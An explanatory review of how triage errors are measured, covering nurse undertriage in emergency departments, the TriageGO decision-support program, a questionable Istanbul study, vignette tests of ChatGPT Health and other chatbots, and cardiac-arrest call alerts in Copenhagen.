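Trauma centres set explicit limits for each kind of error. They use the Cribari matrix, a table that compares the response a patient received (a full trauma team, a smaller one or none) with how serious the injuries proved to be. Overtriage is the share of full-team responses that went to patients without major injuries. Undertriage is the share of patients without a full-team response who had major injuries. *Evaluating large language model workflows in clinical decision support* (Gaber, Shaik and colleagues) cites American College of Surgeons ceilings of 5% for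 undertriage and 35% for overtriage. To keep missed injuries rare, a trauma centre may thus call out its full team unnecessarily about one time in three. The paper also reports undertriage rates of 14% to 34% for triage done before patients reach hospital.

A general emergency department can't simply adopt the 5% ceiling. If levels 1 and 2 stand in for the full trauma team, the Cribari formula gives the Kaiser hospitals an undertriage rate of 56,000 out of 4,352,000, or 1.3%. They would easily meet the ceiling while missing a third of their high-acuity patients. Their overtriage rate would be 89%. The ceilings were meant for injured patients, among whom serious cases are much more common. A general department would do better to set its undertriage limit as a share of its high-acuity patients.

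### Patients whom nurses undertriage more often

Black patients in the Kaiser study had an 18.5% higher risk of undertriage than White patients, after adjustment for vital signs, other illnesses and the hospital they visited. Black men had a 41% higher risk than White women. The risk was also about 30% higher for people taking insulin or a sulfonylurea, another diabetes drug, and 37% higher for people who had recently been in intensive care. A nurse can't easily tell by looking at a patient that they take these drugs or were recently in intensive care, but both facts are in the electronic record, so software could flag them.

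*Emergency Severity Index Version 4 and Triage of Pediatric Emergency Department Patients* (2024) applied similar rules to 1,016,816 children's visits at 21 Kaiser hospitals in the same years. Nurses undertriaged 7.4% of them, overtriaged 58.5% and assigned about a third to the right level. Undertriage was more common in children aged six or over, boys, children with other illnesses and those who came by ambulance. It was also more common in Asian, Black and Hispanic children than in White children. Among adults, the adjusted risk of undertriage for Asian and Hispanic patients was almost the same as for White patients.

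### Weak points of the outcome method

Sax and colleagues compared nurses' decisions with a standard that assumes perfect knowledge of what each patient would need. A nurse who places a man with chest pain in level 2 has made a sound decision even if his heart turns out to be healthy. The figures therefore measure how well triage predicts later care and include errors no nurse could have avoided.

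Treatment can also distort these counts, as it does for sepsis alerts. Suppose a woman arrives wheezing badly, is assigned to level 2 and recovers after one inhaled drug. The rules count her as overtriaged because she used only one resource, although prompt care may be why she needed nothing more. Waiting can have the reverse effect, making a correct decision look like undertriage. Nearly 12,000 of the undertriaged patients had received concentrated glucose, a treatment for low blood sugar, and about half of them were taking diabetes drugs. Some may have been well enough for level 3 on arrival, then developed low blood sugar because they waited hours without food.

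Hospital habits and the supply of beds also affect how many patients count as undertriaged. Sax and colleagues cite research in which emergency doctors differed twofold in how often they admitted patients and how many resources they used. A level 4 patient counts as undertriaged if the doctor orders a scan as well as blood tests, but not if the doctor orders only the blood tests. A level 2 patient who gets an intensive care bed after 50 minutes counts as undertriaged, but would count as correctly triaged if a full unit delayed the bed until 70 minutes. Undertriage rates varied threefold among the 21 hospitals, and the data aren't enough to determine how much of that variation came from the nurses.

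A more serious gap is that the method can fail to count emergencies that both the nurse and the doctor miss. If a nurse places a woman with an early heart attack in level 5 and a doctor sends her home without tests, the nurse's decision counts as correct under the rules. The study did not follow patients after they left, and it excluded those who gave up waiting before a clinician saw them. Both groups could include missed emergencies. If doctors also investigate some groups of patients less thoroughly, the method will understate how often nurses undertriage those patients.

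To check its rules, the team had clinicians review 200 records without knowing the computer's result, and they agreed with it 96% of the time. But the reviewers were the same eight people who had written the rules. Testing on written cases with an agreed answer avoids the problem of treatment changing the outcome, but it can't show what happens with real patients.

### TriageGO

Johns Hopkins University developed TriageGO, a program that advises triage nurses. It uses a random forest, a method that combines the votes of many decision trees, to estimate a patient's risk of critical care (intensive care or death in hospital), emergency surgery and admission. Its inputs are the patient's age, sex, vital signs, main complaint, medical problems and means of arrival. If the risk of critical care or surgery is above a set threshold, the program recommends triage level 1 or 2. Otherwise it uses the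 risk of admission to choose between levels 3, 4 and 5.

The program recommends a triage level within seconds and explains why in plain language. *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025) reports that the nurse says whether she agrees and then assigns a level herself, which may differ from the program's. Because she sees the advice first, she risks automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own better judgement. A nurse who would have chosen level 2 might settle for level 3 if the program recommends it. Some patients could be assigned the wrong level this way even if nurses as a group became more accurate.

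Taylor, Chmura and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care*, compared 174,648 visits to three emergency departments in the north-eastern United States before and after the departments introduced the AI program. The share of critical-care patients whom nurses identified rose from 78.8% to 83.1%, so the share they missed fell by about a fifth. The time from arrival to the first care area fell from 12 to 8 minutes.

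The share of patients whom nurses placed in levels 1 and 2 fell from 27.3% to 24.9%, according to counts in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026). Nurses therefore did not catch more critical-care patients by placing a larger share of patients in those levels. If the patients were comparable, nurses had become better at telling who was critically ill.

The share of patients in levels 4 and 5, the least urgent, rose from 23.9% to 35.4%, but some of the increase may reflect a new definition of the levels. TriageGO separates levels 3 to 5 by the chance of admission, whereas the Emergency Severity Index separates them by expected resources. A healthy young man with stomach pain might need blood tests and a scan but would almost certainly go home. The index puts him in level 3, while TriageGO could recommend level 4. Sax and colleagues' rules would count him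 as undertriaged at level 4, so if a hospital used both TriageGO and these rules, its undertriage rate would rise even if nobody came to harm.

### How much of the improvement came from the software?

The study had no control group. The three departments introduced the program at different times between May 2021 and April 2023, so a single outside event is unlikely to explain the results. But each comparison was between the 180 days before the start and the 180 days after. At a site that began in May 2021 or April 2023, this meant comparing mostly winter with mostly summer, when patients come in with different illnesses. The first site's earlier period also fell during the pandemic, when many people were avoiding hospitals.

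Visits rose by 9.6% after the change. Levin and colleagues attribute the increase to capacity freed by the program, but their own figures suggest that this explains only part of it. After adjusting for other factors, they estimate that the program shortened the typical stay of 311 minutes by 15.6 minutes, or 5%. A full department whose patients leave 5% sooner can treat about 5% more patients, so the rest of the increase must have come from elsewhere, perhaps from patients returning after the pandemic. If many of these patients had minor complaints, they would also have raised the share of patients in levels 4 and 5.

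The researchers had a financial interest in the results. Johns Hopkins, Scott Levin and Jeremiah Hinson receive royalties from the technology, which the university has licensed to Radiometer, a subsidiary of Danaher. Levin and Hinson work for another Danaher subsidiary, and Hinson was also an author of the 2025 study. Taylor has received research funding from a third. Levin and colleagues disclose all this, and it doesn't make the figures wrong. But the Epic Sepsis Model did much worse when outside researchers tested it than in the company's own tests, which is a good reason to test TriageGO independently too.

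Hospitals may also buy the program for reasons unrelated to missed emergencies. Levin and colleagues estimate that the three departments' operating margin rose by $12.6 million over the 180 days, mainly because they treated more patients with the same staff and buildings. Under a method that assumes every visit costs the same, the estimated gain was only $0.9 million. Neither calculation includes the cost of missed emergencies, so a program that moved patients through faster but missed more critically ill ones could look just as profitable.

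### Do nurses add anything to the model?

Taylor and colleagues grouped the nurses by how often they agreed with TriageGO. Nurses who agreed often generally did better than the program alone, while those who agreed less did worse than it. The researchers acknowledge that the first group may simply have been better at triage, so the result does not show that nurses should follow the advice.

Good nurses would often agree with a good program even if they never saw its advice. Suppose a program correctly classifies 80% of patients as "urgent" or "not urgent". A nurse who is independently right 90% of the time will agree with it in 74% of cases, while one who is right 60% of the time will agree in 56%. To learn whether the advice improves decisions, researchers would need to record each nurse's choice before showing the advice, or show the advice only for a random selection of patients.

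According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds*, more than 500 nurses at seven hospitals in New York's Mount Sinai system predicted at triage which patients would need admission. Researchers compared their predictions with a model's over two months and nearly 50,000 visits. The nurses identified 64.8% of the patients who were admitted, the model identified 70.8%, and combining the two did no better than the model alone, according to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service.

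The Mount Sinai result need not contradict that of Taylor and colleagues, whose best nurses beat their program, because the Mount Sinai study averaged over all its nurses and the task was different. Admission depends partly on age, medical history and local habits, which a model can learn from a million past visits. Nurses can contribute more to judging whether a patient is about to collapse, because they can see the patient's colour and hear the patient's breathing. The Mount Sinai result supports using software to forecast the need for beds, but it provides little evidence about whether software should decide who waits.

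### The 61% difference in Istanbul

Few studies have examined whether patients fare better when software assists with triage. A systematic review, *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments*, included only six studies, the smallest with 146 patients. A later study, *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026), compared three systems at a state hospital in Istanbul over 23 days in autumn 2024. Nurses used each one to triage 6,000 adults. One was Infermedica, a Polish company's software that asks about symptoms and recommends an urgency category. The others were the Emergency Severity Index and the Manchester Triage System, which uses flowcharts to assign patients to one of five colours.

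The odds of dying in the emergency department were 61% lower with Infermedica than with Manchester (odds ratio 0.39, 95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.47). Other results pointed the same way:

| | Infermedica | Emergency Severity Index | Manchester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average wait for a doctor | 15 minutes | 25 minutes | 35 minutes |
| Complications | 4.4% | 7.2% | 10.3% |
| Patients at "poor risk" | 9.9% | 10.2% | 20.0% |
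| Average satisfaction, out of 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Lowest and highest satisfaction score | 8 and 10 | 7 and 9 | 6 and 8 |

Software could plausibly save some lives by getting patients to a doctor 20 minutes sooner. But the study excluded the patients for whom 20 minutes matters most, those who arrived with unstable vital signs or needed immediate life-saving treatment.

The implied number of deaths is also hard to believe. The width of a confidence interval for an odds ratio depends mainly on the number of deaths, and an interval this narrow implies roughly 150 in the Infermedica group and 370 in the Manchester group. That would mean about 6% of the Manchester patients died in the emergency department, even though the study excluded the sickest arrivals. At the Kaiser hospitals, only 1.3% of all emergency patients went to intensive care.

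The groups don't seem to have been comparable either. Twice as many Manchester patients were at "poor risk", a category that Boğa defined by the same vital signs and symptoms for all three systems. Random allocation of 18,000 people would almost never produce such a gap. If all deaths had been among poor-risk patients, and at the same rate in each group, this imbalance alone would have made deaths about half as common with Infermedica. Boğa adjusted the odds ratio for vital signs and triage category, but patients who differ this much at the start probably also differ in ways that weren't recorded.

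The paper describes the allocation as randomised but the design as observational. The study excluded people who visited more than once while it was running. Nobody could have known this at a patient's first visit, so at least some of the selection must have happened after triage. Nurses and doctors knew which system they were using, and Boğa acknowledges that enthusiasm for the new software may have affected the results.

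Other figures are inconsistent or very unusual. Two doctors checked 300 charts per group for triage errors, but the results table reports 57, 130 and 162 errors out of 6,000. About 12,800 patients answered the satisfaction survey, and apparently all respondents triaged with Infermedica gave a score of 8 or higher, while all those triaged with Manchester gave 8 or lower. Such a clear split is very rare in surveys of thousands of people. Outside researchers would need to check the patient-level data before a hospital relied on any of these results. Boğa declares no financial ties to the systems' developers and warns that the study can't establish cause.

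The Manchester system may still have weaknesses. *Comment on van wegen et al* (Mirhaghi, 2025) discusses a study in which 6.3% of patients in the system's least urgent category died in hospital, compared with 0.8% under the Emergency Severity Index. That study compared triage systems without AI, so even if the whole difference were real, a hospital could get the benefit by switching to another paper protocol.

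A convincing trial would randomly assign patients on arrival, include the sickest, and count deaths over the following 30 days, wherever they occurred. Such a trial is feasible in emergency care, because researchers in a Dutch hospital have already run a randomised trial that tested showing doctors a risk score.

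## ChatGPT Health and the measurement of missed emergencies

Someone who consults a chatbot at home may have no triage nurse to overrule it if it underrates the urgency of their condition. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) announced a version of ChatGPT for health questions on 7 January 2026. Two days later, researchers at the Mount Sinai health system in New York began testing it, and in February they reported that it had undertriaged 52% of emergencies, a figure based on only two illnesses. A later study gave the same cases to six other models and found undertriage rates from 17% to 50%, depending on the wording of the case and the form of the answer.

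Researchers can count triage nurses' errors by checking records of the care that patients later received, but most chatbot users leave no such records. Tests of chatbots therefore rely mainly on written cases, known as vignettes.

### Sixty cases in sixteen variants

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) started with 30 medical scenarios. Clinicians wrote each scenario as two vignettes, one with only symptoms and medical history and one that added measurements such as vital signs and laboratory results. Three doctors then used published guidelines to decide which of four urgency levels to accept for each of the 60 vignettes. They accepted only one level for half of the vignettes (clear cases) and either of two neighbouring levels for the other half (borderline cases).

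Each vignette had 16 variants, covering every combination of the patient's race (Black or White), the patient's gender (man or woman), whether the patient mentioned someone else's opinion of the symptoms, and whether the patient faced an obstacle such as a lack of insurance. The team entered the resulting 960 prompts in separate conversations between 9 and 11 January. Their log lists the underlying model as gpt-5-mini thinking, a smaller version of OpenAI's GPT-5.

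The prompt asked for a short explanation, a single letter from A to D and a confidence rating. It told the chatbot to use only the information in the message, and to choose a letter even if it would normally ask questions first. These were the results for the clear cases:

| Correct level | Answers | Too low | Correct | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: monitor at home | 128 | (not possible) | 35% | 65% |
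| B: see a doctor within weeks | 128 | 6% | 93% | 1% |
| C: see a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 1% | 77% | 22% |
| D: go to the emergency department now | 64 | 52% | 48% | (not possible) |

The 65% of non-urgent cases that ChatGPT Health overtriaged are much less worrying than the 52% of emergencies it undertriaged. It never sent any of the non-urgent patients to an emergency department, and most errors were off by only one level. Some are also debatable. For a young adult with rectal bleeding, the doctors chose "monitor at home" and the chatbot chose a more urgent level in 31 of 32 answers, which many people would consider sensible caution.

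The overtriage rate was 34% when the message included measurements and 95% when it did not. Few people at home have a recent blood test or throat swab to report, so the rate for them is probably closer to 95%.

The chatbot's stated confidence was little help in spotting errors. It averaged 79% for correct answers and 76% for wrong ones, according to the *Peer Review File* published with the study. Among answers to the same vignette, confidence did not predict which were right.

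### Where the 52% comes from

Only four of the clear vignettes were emergencies, and they covered two illnesses. One was a severe asthma attack. The other was diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. The supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* gives the results for each, along with four textbook emergencies that the team added later:

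| Emergency | Symptoms only | With measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 15 of 16 undertriaged | 13 of 16 undertriaged |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 0 of 16 | 5 of 16 |
| Stroke | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Anaphylaxis (severe allergic reaction) | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Bacterial meningitis | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Aortic dissection (a tear in the main artery) | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

The 52% is the 33 undertriaged answers in the first two rows, out of 64. Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33.

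The asthma patient was 36 and had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times. In the version with measurements, the patient had low blood oxygen and slightly raised carbon dioxide, which the researchers regard as signs that breathing may soon fail. ChatGPT Health often mentioned the warning signs, but it also noted that the patient could still speak in full sentences, and it usually recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. In the ketoacidosis case, measurements seem to have made the chatbot's advice worse. It recommended the emergency department every time when it had only symptoms, but with laboratory results it sometimes cited normal potassium and kidney function as reassuring.

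With the textbook emergencies included, the undertriage rate is 33 of 192, or 17%. The team added these cases after a reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, and ran them on 27 January, by which time OpenAI may already have changed the model. The 17% isn't a general rate for emergencies, since adding more textbook cases would lower it further. People may also be more likely to ask a chatbot whether to wait until morning with a stubborn asthma attack than with sudden paralysis, for which they may call an ambulance without consulting one.

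The undertriage rate also depends on which cases the doctors counted as emergencies. For another 12 scenarios, including appendicitis and bleeding from the upper gut, they accepted either C or D. ChatGPT Health chose C in 73% of those answers. If a stricter panel had accepted only D, the emergency department, for all 12, undertriage would have been about 70% before the textbook cases were added. That figure is not a better estimate, because the doctors had reasons for accepting C.

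The publicity did not make any of this obvious. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) reports that the chatbot handled textbook emergencies well but undertriaged more than half of the cases that doctors considered emergencies. A reader could easily assume that there were dozens of different cases.

### Why sixteen variants are not sixteen patients

If an examiner asks a medical student the same question about asthma 16 times, changing only the patient's sex, race and insurance, a student who doesn't know the answer will get nearly all 16 wrong. These errors reveal only one gap in the student's knowledge.

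If the 64 emergency answers had concerned 64 unrelated patients, the 95% confidence interval around 52% would run from about 40% to 63%. Answers to the same vignette tend to agree, however, so they carry less information. A standard correction is

effective number of cases = n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

where n is the number of answers, m is the number per vignette and ρ is how alike the answers to one vignette are, from 0 (no more alike than answers to different vignettes) to 1 (identical). The four asthma and ketoacidosis results imply a ρ of about 0.62. The 64 answers are therefore worth 64 / (1 + 15 × 0.62), or about six unrelated cases. Three misses in six cases would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 12% to 88%. Even that is generous, because the four vignettes describe only two patients.

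One of the journal's reviewers objected that the model "isn't truly being stress tested 960 times" if the variations barely affect its answers, and the researchers agreed.

The design is better suited to testing whether a single detail changes the advice, since everything else in the message stays the same. Race, for example, had no clear effect. In the clear cases at levels C and D, ChatGPT Health undertriaged Black patients in 19 of 112 answers and White patients in 16 of 112. But the data are compatible with an undertriage rate anywhere from 8 percentage points lower to 14 points higher for Black patients, so they don't show that the chatbot treats both groups equally.

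### The effect of a friend's opinion

The only detail that clearly affected the recommendations was someone else's opinion of the symptoms, such as "My friend said it's nothing serious". Psychologists call this anchoring. The baseline patient was a White man with no such remark and no obstacle to care. In borderline cases, the recommendation differed from his in 32 of 240 answers with a remark (13.3%) and 8 of 240 without one (3.3%).

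The paper reports this as an odds ratio of 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6). The share of changed answers rose fourfold, not twelvefold, and the raw counts give an odds ratio of about 4.5. The larger figure comes from a statistical model that compares answers within the same vignette. Such models typically give a higher odds ratio when vignettes differ a lot.

Most of the changes were also harmless by the study's standard, since 30 of the 32 answers stayed within the range the doctors accepted. Some remarks were falsely alarming rather than falsely reassuring. Of the 40 changed answers, with and without a remark, 21 moved towards less urgent care and 19 towards more urgent care.

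Anchoring doesn't explain the missed asthma attacks. In the clear cases, ChatGPT Health undertriaged in 15 of 112 answers when the prompt included an anchoring remark and in 20 of 112 when it didn't, a difference that could easily be chance.

### The same emergencies in other formats

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, argue that much of the 52% may come from the way the test was set up. Nobody using a chatbot at home asks for a single letter or forbids questions. The team, based mainly at Macquarie University in Sydney, gave the baseline variant of all 60 vignettes to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that were current in early 2026. They used the original wording and a version rewritten to sound like a patient, with the same facts, and asked for either a letter or an ordinary written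 answer. In the autumn 2026 version of their paper, the results for the four emergency vignettes are:

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Undertriaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with explanation and confidence | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Patient's own style | Letter only | 21% |
| Patient's own style | Free text | 50% |

Two language models converted each free-text answer into a letter for scoring. With patient-style wording, every answer that counted as undertriage was converted to a C ("within 24–48 hours"), but the advice in these answers was usually more urgent than that. For the ketoacidosis patient with no laboratory results, the typical advice was to check blood sugar and ketones immediately, see a doctor that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them.

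A single letter can't express a plan like that. The scale has no level for "today", which falls between C and D, and the scoring models had instructions to ignore advice about what to do if things turned out worse. Across all 60 vignettes, about 60% of the free-text answers advised more urgent care depending on something the patient still had to check or report, and 37% asked the patient a question.

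Whether such an answer is a missed emergency depends on what the patient does next. A patient who checks her blood sugar, finds it high and goes straight to hospital has received good advice. If she has no meter and waits until tomorrow to see how she feels, the C fairly describes the effect of the advice.

The two teams also disagree about the asthma case. Ramaswamy and colleagues write that no experienced clinician would delay care for the emergencies that the chatbot missed. The doctor who audited answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not consider the emergency department the only defensible choice for the asthma patient. If C were acceptable for asthma, ChatGPT Health's undertriage rate would fall from 52% to 16% (5 of 32). But the auditor was an author of that team's paper and checked only 24 answers, while three doctors set the original standard.

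An earlier experiment by the same team had suggested that free-text answers improve triage. Using its own asthma case, the team had each model answer 25 times by choosing a letter and 25 times in free text. GPT-5.2 recommended the emergency department in four of the letter answers and all 25 free-text answers, while Gemini 3.1 Pro went from none to all 25. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats. The first version of the paper concluded that format, "not model capability", drives triage failure, and that natural conversation corrects it. The team withdrew that claim after the larger experiment, in which free text did slightly worse overall.

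### What the reply leaves open

Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, because it wasn't available in Australia, so their results can't show how it would have answered in free text.

Prompt format also cannot explain the gap between ChatGPT Health, which undertriaged emergencies in 52% of its answers, and six other models, which did so in 17% of theirs when given the same kind of prompt. Fraile Navarro and colleagues suggest comparing the 17% with only ChatGPT Health's answers to the baseline variants, where it got one of four wrong. But one of the three correct answers was the only correct one among its 16 answers to the symptoms-only asthma case. The full 64 answers are a better guide to how it handles these four vignettes.

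Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *OpenEvidence Errs on the Safe Side in a Structured Test*, ran the same vignettes on OpenEvidence, a chatbot for doctors. In the emergency cases, 12.5% of its answers were undertriaged. ChatGPT Health in January 2026 may therefore have been unusually weak on these cases, perhaps because it used a smaller model.

The 17% may be too low, however, because it comes from a single variant of each vignette. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave two models all 16 variants of each symptoms-only emergency, GPT-5.2 sent every patient to the emergency department. Claude Opus 4.6, without extended reasoning, sent the patient there in only 7 of 16 answers about asthma and 9 of 16 about ketoacidosis, missing half of the emergencies overall.

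The format comparison is also limited in what it can prove, because each format produced new answers. A model asked for a letter may have given different advice rather than the same advice in a form that scored better. Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge this, although elsewhere they call the advice "identical".

### Does conversation help?

OpenAI objected to the Mount Sinai study on similar grounds. A spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold" and misrepresents the product's real-world performance. The company told Medical Economics in March 2026 that ChatGPT Health was meant for conversations in which users answer follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of people had access while OpenAI worked on safety. Mount Sinai had said that about 40 million people used ChatGPT Health daily, but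 that figure probably refers to everyone who asks ChatGPT about health.

Follow-up questions could help. For example, asking an asthma patient whether their inhaler is still working can reveal how urgent the case is. But a randomised study from Oxford found that real conversations can also produce worse results than tests with complete written cases.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 adults in the UK descriptions of medical situations and asked them to imagine facing these at home. Participants named the conditions that might be responsible and chose one of five actions, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to consult one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to use whatever they normally would, which was mostly internet search or their own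 knowledge.

The models, working alone from the full description, named a relevant condition 95% of the time and chose the right action 56% of the time. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition less than 35% of the time and chose the right action less than 44% of the time. They were no better than the control group at choosing an action, and worse at naming conditions.

Part of the loss came from what people told the models. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message left out important information, and the participant added more symptoms later in only seven of those. The models named a relevant condition in about two thirds to three quarters of conversations, compared with 95% when they worked alone. Participants then added to the loss by often leaving the correct suggestion out of their final answer. The models also gave inconsistent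 advice. When two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The contrast is smaller for triage than for naming conditions, since the models alone chose the right action only a little over half the time. The participants were also imagining an illness from a written description. Someone who is actually short of breath might describe the symptom better, or be too frightened to describe it well. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may respond with better questions.

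Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients did better than the real people, and their results were only weakly correlated with people's results on the same model and case. A chatbot that does well with simulated patients may therefore not do well with the public. The study also makes the conditional plans in Fraile Navarro and colleagues' results look less safe, because they work only if the patient remembers and follows them.

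### Psychiatric emergencies

Ramaswamy and colleagues also checked whether ChatGPT Health showed a banner with a crisis line to users who described suicidal thoughts. The banner appeared for only 4 of 14 vignettes. For one patient, it appeared in all 16 answers when the message contained only symptoms, and in none when the message also included normal laboratory results. The paper describes the banner as appearing more reliably when the risk was lower, but the researchers told reviewers that they had found no systematic relationship with severity, which is the safer conclusion from seven scenarios.

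*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test of the advice itself. It used 112 vignettes covering conditions such as psychosis, eating disorders and confusion, and 28 of them were emergencies. A language model wrote the vignettes and a psychiatrist checked them. Almost all the chatbots' answers date from late March 2026.

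The chatbots undertriaged emergencies in 23 of 415 answers, or 5.5%. The confidence interval is 1.8% to 15.9%, which allows for the 15 chatbots having answered questions about the same 28 emergencies. If the 415 answers were independent, the interval would be about 4% to 8%. When the researchers instead defined emergencies as cases that at least 75% of clinicians had rated as such, the undertriage rate was 8.1%.

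Of the 786 wrong answers, 763 were overtriage, meaning they recommended more urgent care than the reference standard. For patients who needed an assessment within a week, the chatbots chose the right level only 20% of the time. Chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to overtriage more. The chatbots mostly agreed on which cases were more urgent than others but set different thresholds between levels, as two hospitals might when using the same early-warning model.

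The explanations for the missed emergencies resemble those in the asthma case. The chatbots often recognised that a patient was getting much worse, but justified waiting a day or two by noting no active suicidal intent or violence. In both tests, the lack of a textbook danger sign seems to have outweighed other evidence of danger.

Free text did not raise the miss rate in this study. In a second run on 9 April, the researchers removed the four levels from the instructions and asked for a one-sentence recommendation that included when to seek care. The chatbots undertriaged 3.8% of emergencies in this run. The difference from the Sydney study may be because one sentence leaves little room for the conditional plans that were hard to score there.

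These figures probably overstate the chatbots' performance. The typical message was 564 words long and contained every fact needed for the decision, which is a lot to expect from someone in a crisis. Two authors work for Microsoft, which paid for the clinicians' ratings and makes a competing health chatbot that was not among the 15.

### Tests of newer models

OpenAI has changed its models since the January test. In June 2026, the company said that its default model for free users, GPT-5.5 Instant, now matched its most advanced models on its own health evaluations (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT*).

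The most useful outside test of a newer version took place between 1 and 15 July. Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, put 150 questions about breathing and lung problems to three chatbots through their public websites. The chatbots answered in free text, and lung specialists who didn't know which one had written each answer graded it against criteria set in advance. Fifty of the questions described emergencies:

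| | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable urgency | 84% | 72% | 62% |
| Undertriaged | 8% | 16% | 22% |
| Neither | 8% | 12% | 16% |

The last row follows from the other two and is puzzling, because advice can't be too urgent when the correct level is the highest one. The answers in that row may have given no clear recommendation. If so, ChatGPT-5.5 did not clearly direct the patient to emergency care in up to 16% of cases, twice its undertriage rate.

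Fifty different emergencies give a much firmer estimate than four vignettes, although the 95% confidence interval around ChatGPT-5.5's 8% still runs from about 2% to 19%. The drop from 52% to 8% doesn't measure how much ChatGPT improved, because the cases, the format and the product all changed. To measure that, researchers would have to give the new version the original vignettes in the original format. The product has also changed again since Xiao and colleagues finished testing. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a wider release to American users on 23 July.

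High overall accuracy can also reflect the choice of cases. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (October 2026) reported that six models chose the right triage level in 89% of answers. Half of the 50 cases were emergencies, so a program that sent everyone to the emergency department would have scored 50% and missed no emergencies. Among real users, most of whom do not have emergencies, the same program would be right far less often.

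The review *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (October 2026) found undertriage rates from 2% to 17.2%. The study with the lowest rate seems to have counted only errors that could cause harm, which may explain part of the gap. In another study, 53% of the patients whom the software told to seek emergency care did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours. Some may have recovered or gone elsewhere, but a test that scores only the software's advice would count them all as successes.

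## Cardiac arrest calls in Copenhagen and risk scores in a Dutch hospital

Trained staff, like patients at home using a chatbot, don't always follow software's advice. In two randomised trials, in Copenhagen's emergency call centre and a Dutch emergency department, the software did its task better than the staff, but showing them its output hardly changed their decisions. In a more recent Swedish trial, software had a larger effect on decisions.

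### Recordings from 2014

In a cardiac arrest, the heart stops pumping blood and the patient loses consciousness. Chest compressions from a bystander can keep some blood flowing until an ambulance arrives, so the dispatcher who answers the emergency call has to recognise the arrest from the caller's description and explain how to give compressions. *Optimising telecommunicator recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* (Juul Grabmayr, Dicker and colleagues, 2024) cites a review in which dispatchers recognised 79% of arrests overall, with results ranging from 46% to 98%. Studies most often mention agonal breathing as the obstacle. This is the gasping or snoring of a dying patient, which callers and dispatchers often mistake for normal breathing.

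Copenhagen's ambulance service tested software that analyses the words spoken in emergency calls. In *Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest*, Blomberg, Folke and colleagues (2019) ran it on recordings from 2014. The software recognised 84.1% of the cardiac arrests, compared with 72.5% for the dispatchers, according to a news summary, *Machine learning to recognise cardiac arrest in emergency calls* (2019). It raised more false alarms, with a specificity of 97.3% compared with the dispatchers' 98.8%. It was also faster, with a median time to recognition of 44 seconds compared with 54, according to a second summary, *Machine learning tool to recognise cardiac arrest in emergency calls*.

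### The Copenhagen trial

The service then tested the same software on live calls from September 2018 to December 2019. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) report the results in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*. Every second, the software recalculated the probability of a cardiac arrest from everything said so far. When the probability crossed the alert threshold, a computer determined at random whether the dispatcher would see an alert. The trial therefore included only calls that the software had flagged, 5,242 in all.

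The alert appeared prominently on the dispatcher's main screen but did not interrupt other work, and dispatchers could ignore it. If they accepted it, they were to immediately send an ambulance and a vehicle staffed by a doctor.

More than 80% of the flagged calls turned out not to involve a cardiac arrest. After removing these and some others, such as calls in which someone had already started resuscitation, the researchers had 654 confirmed arrests to analyse:

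| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time until the software flagged the call | 1.39 minutes | 1.33 minutes |
| Average time until the dispatcher recognised the arrest | 1.71 minutes | 1.70 minutes |
| Dispatcher gave instructions for resuscitation | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the gain in recognition, calculated from the counts, runs from about −2 to +7 percentage points, so the alerts may have done nothing or helped a little.

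### How much room was there for improvement?

The researchers had designed the trial to detect a gain of ten percentage points, roughly the software's lead over dispatchers in the old recordings. But dispatchers in the control group missed only 9.5% of the arrests, so even if the alerts had led dispatchers to recognise every arrest, the gain would have been only 9.5 percentage points. The trial would have needed about 460 arrests in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 50% reduction in missed arrests.

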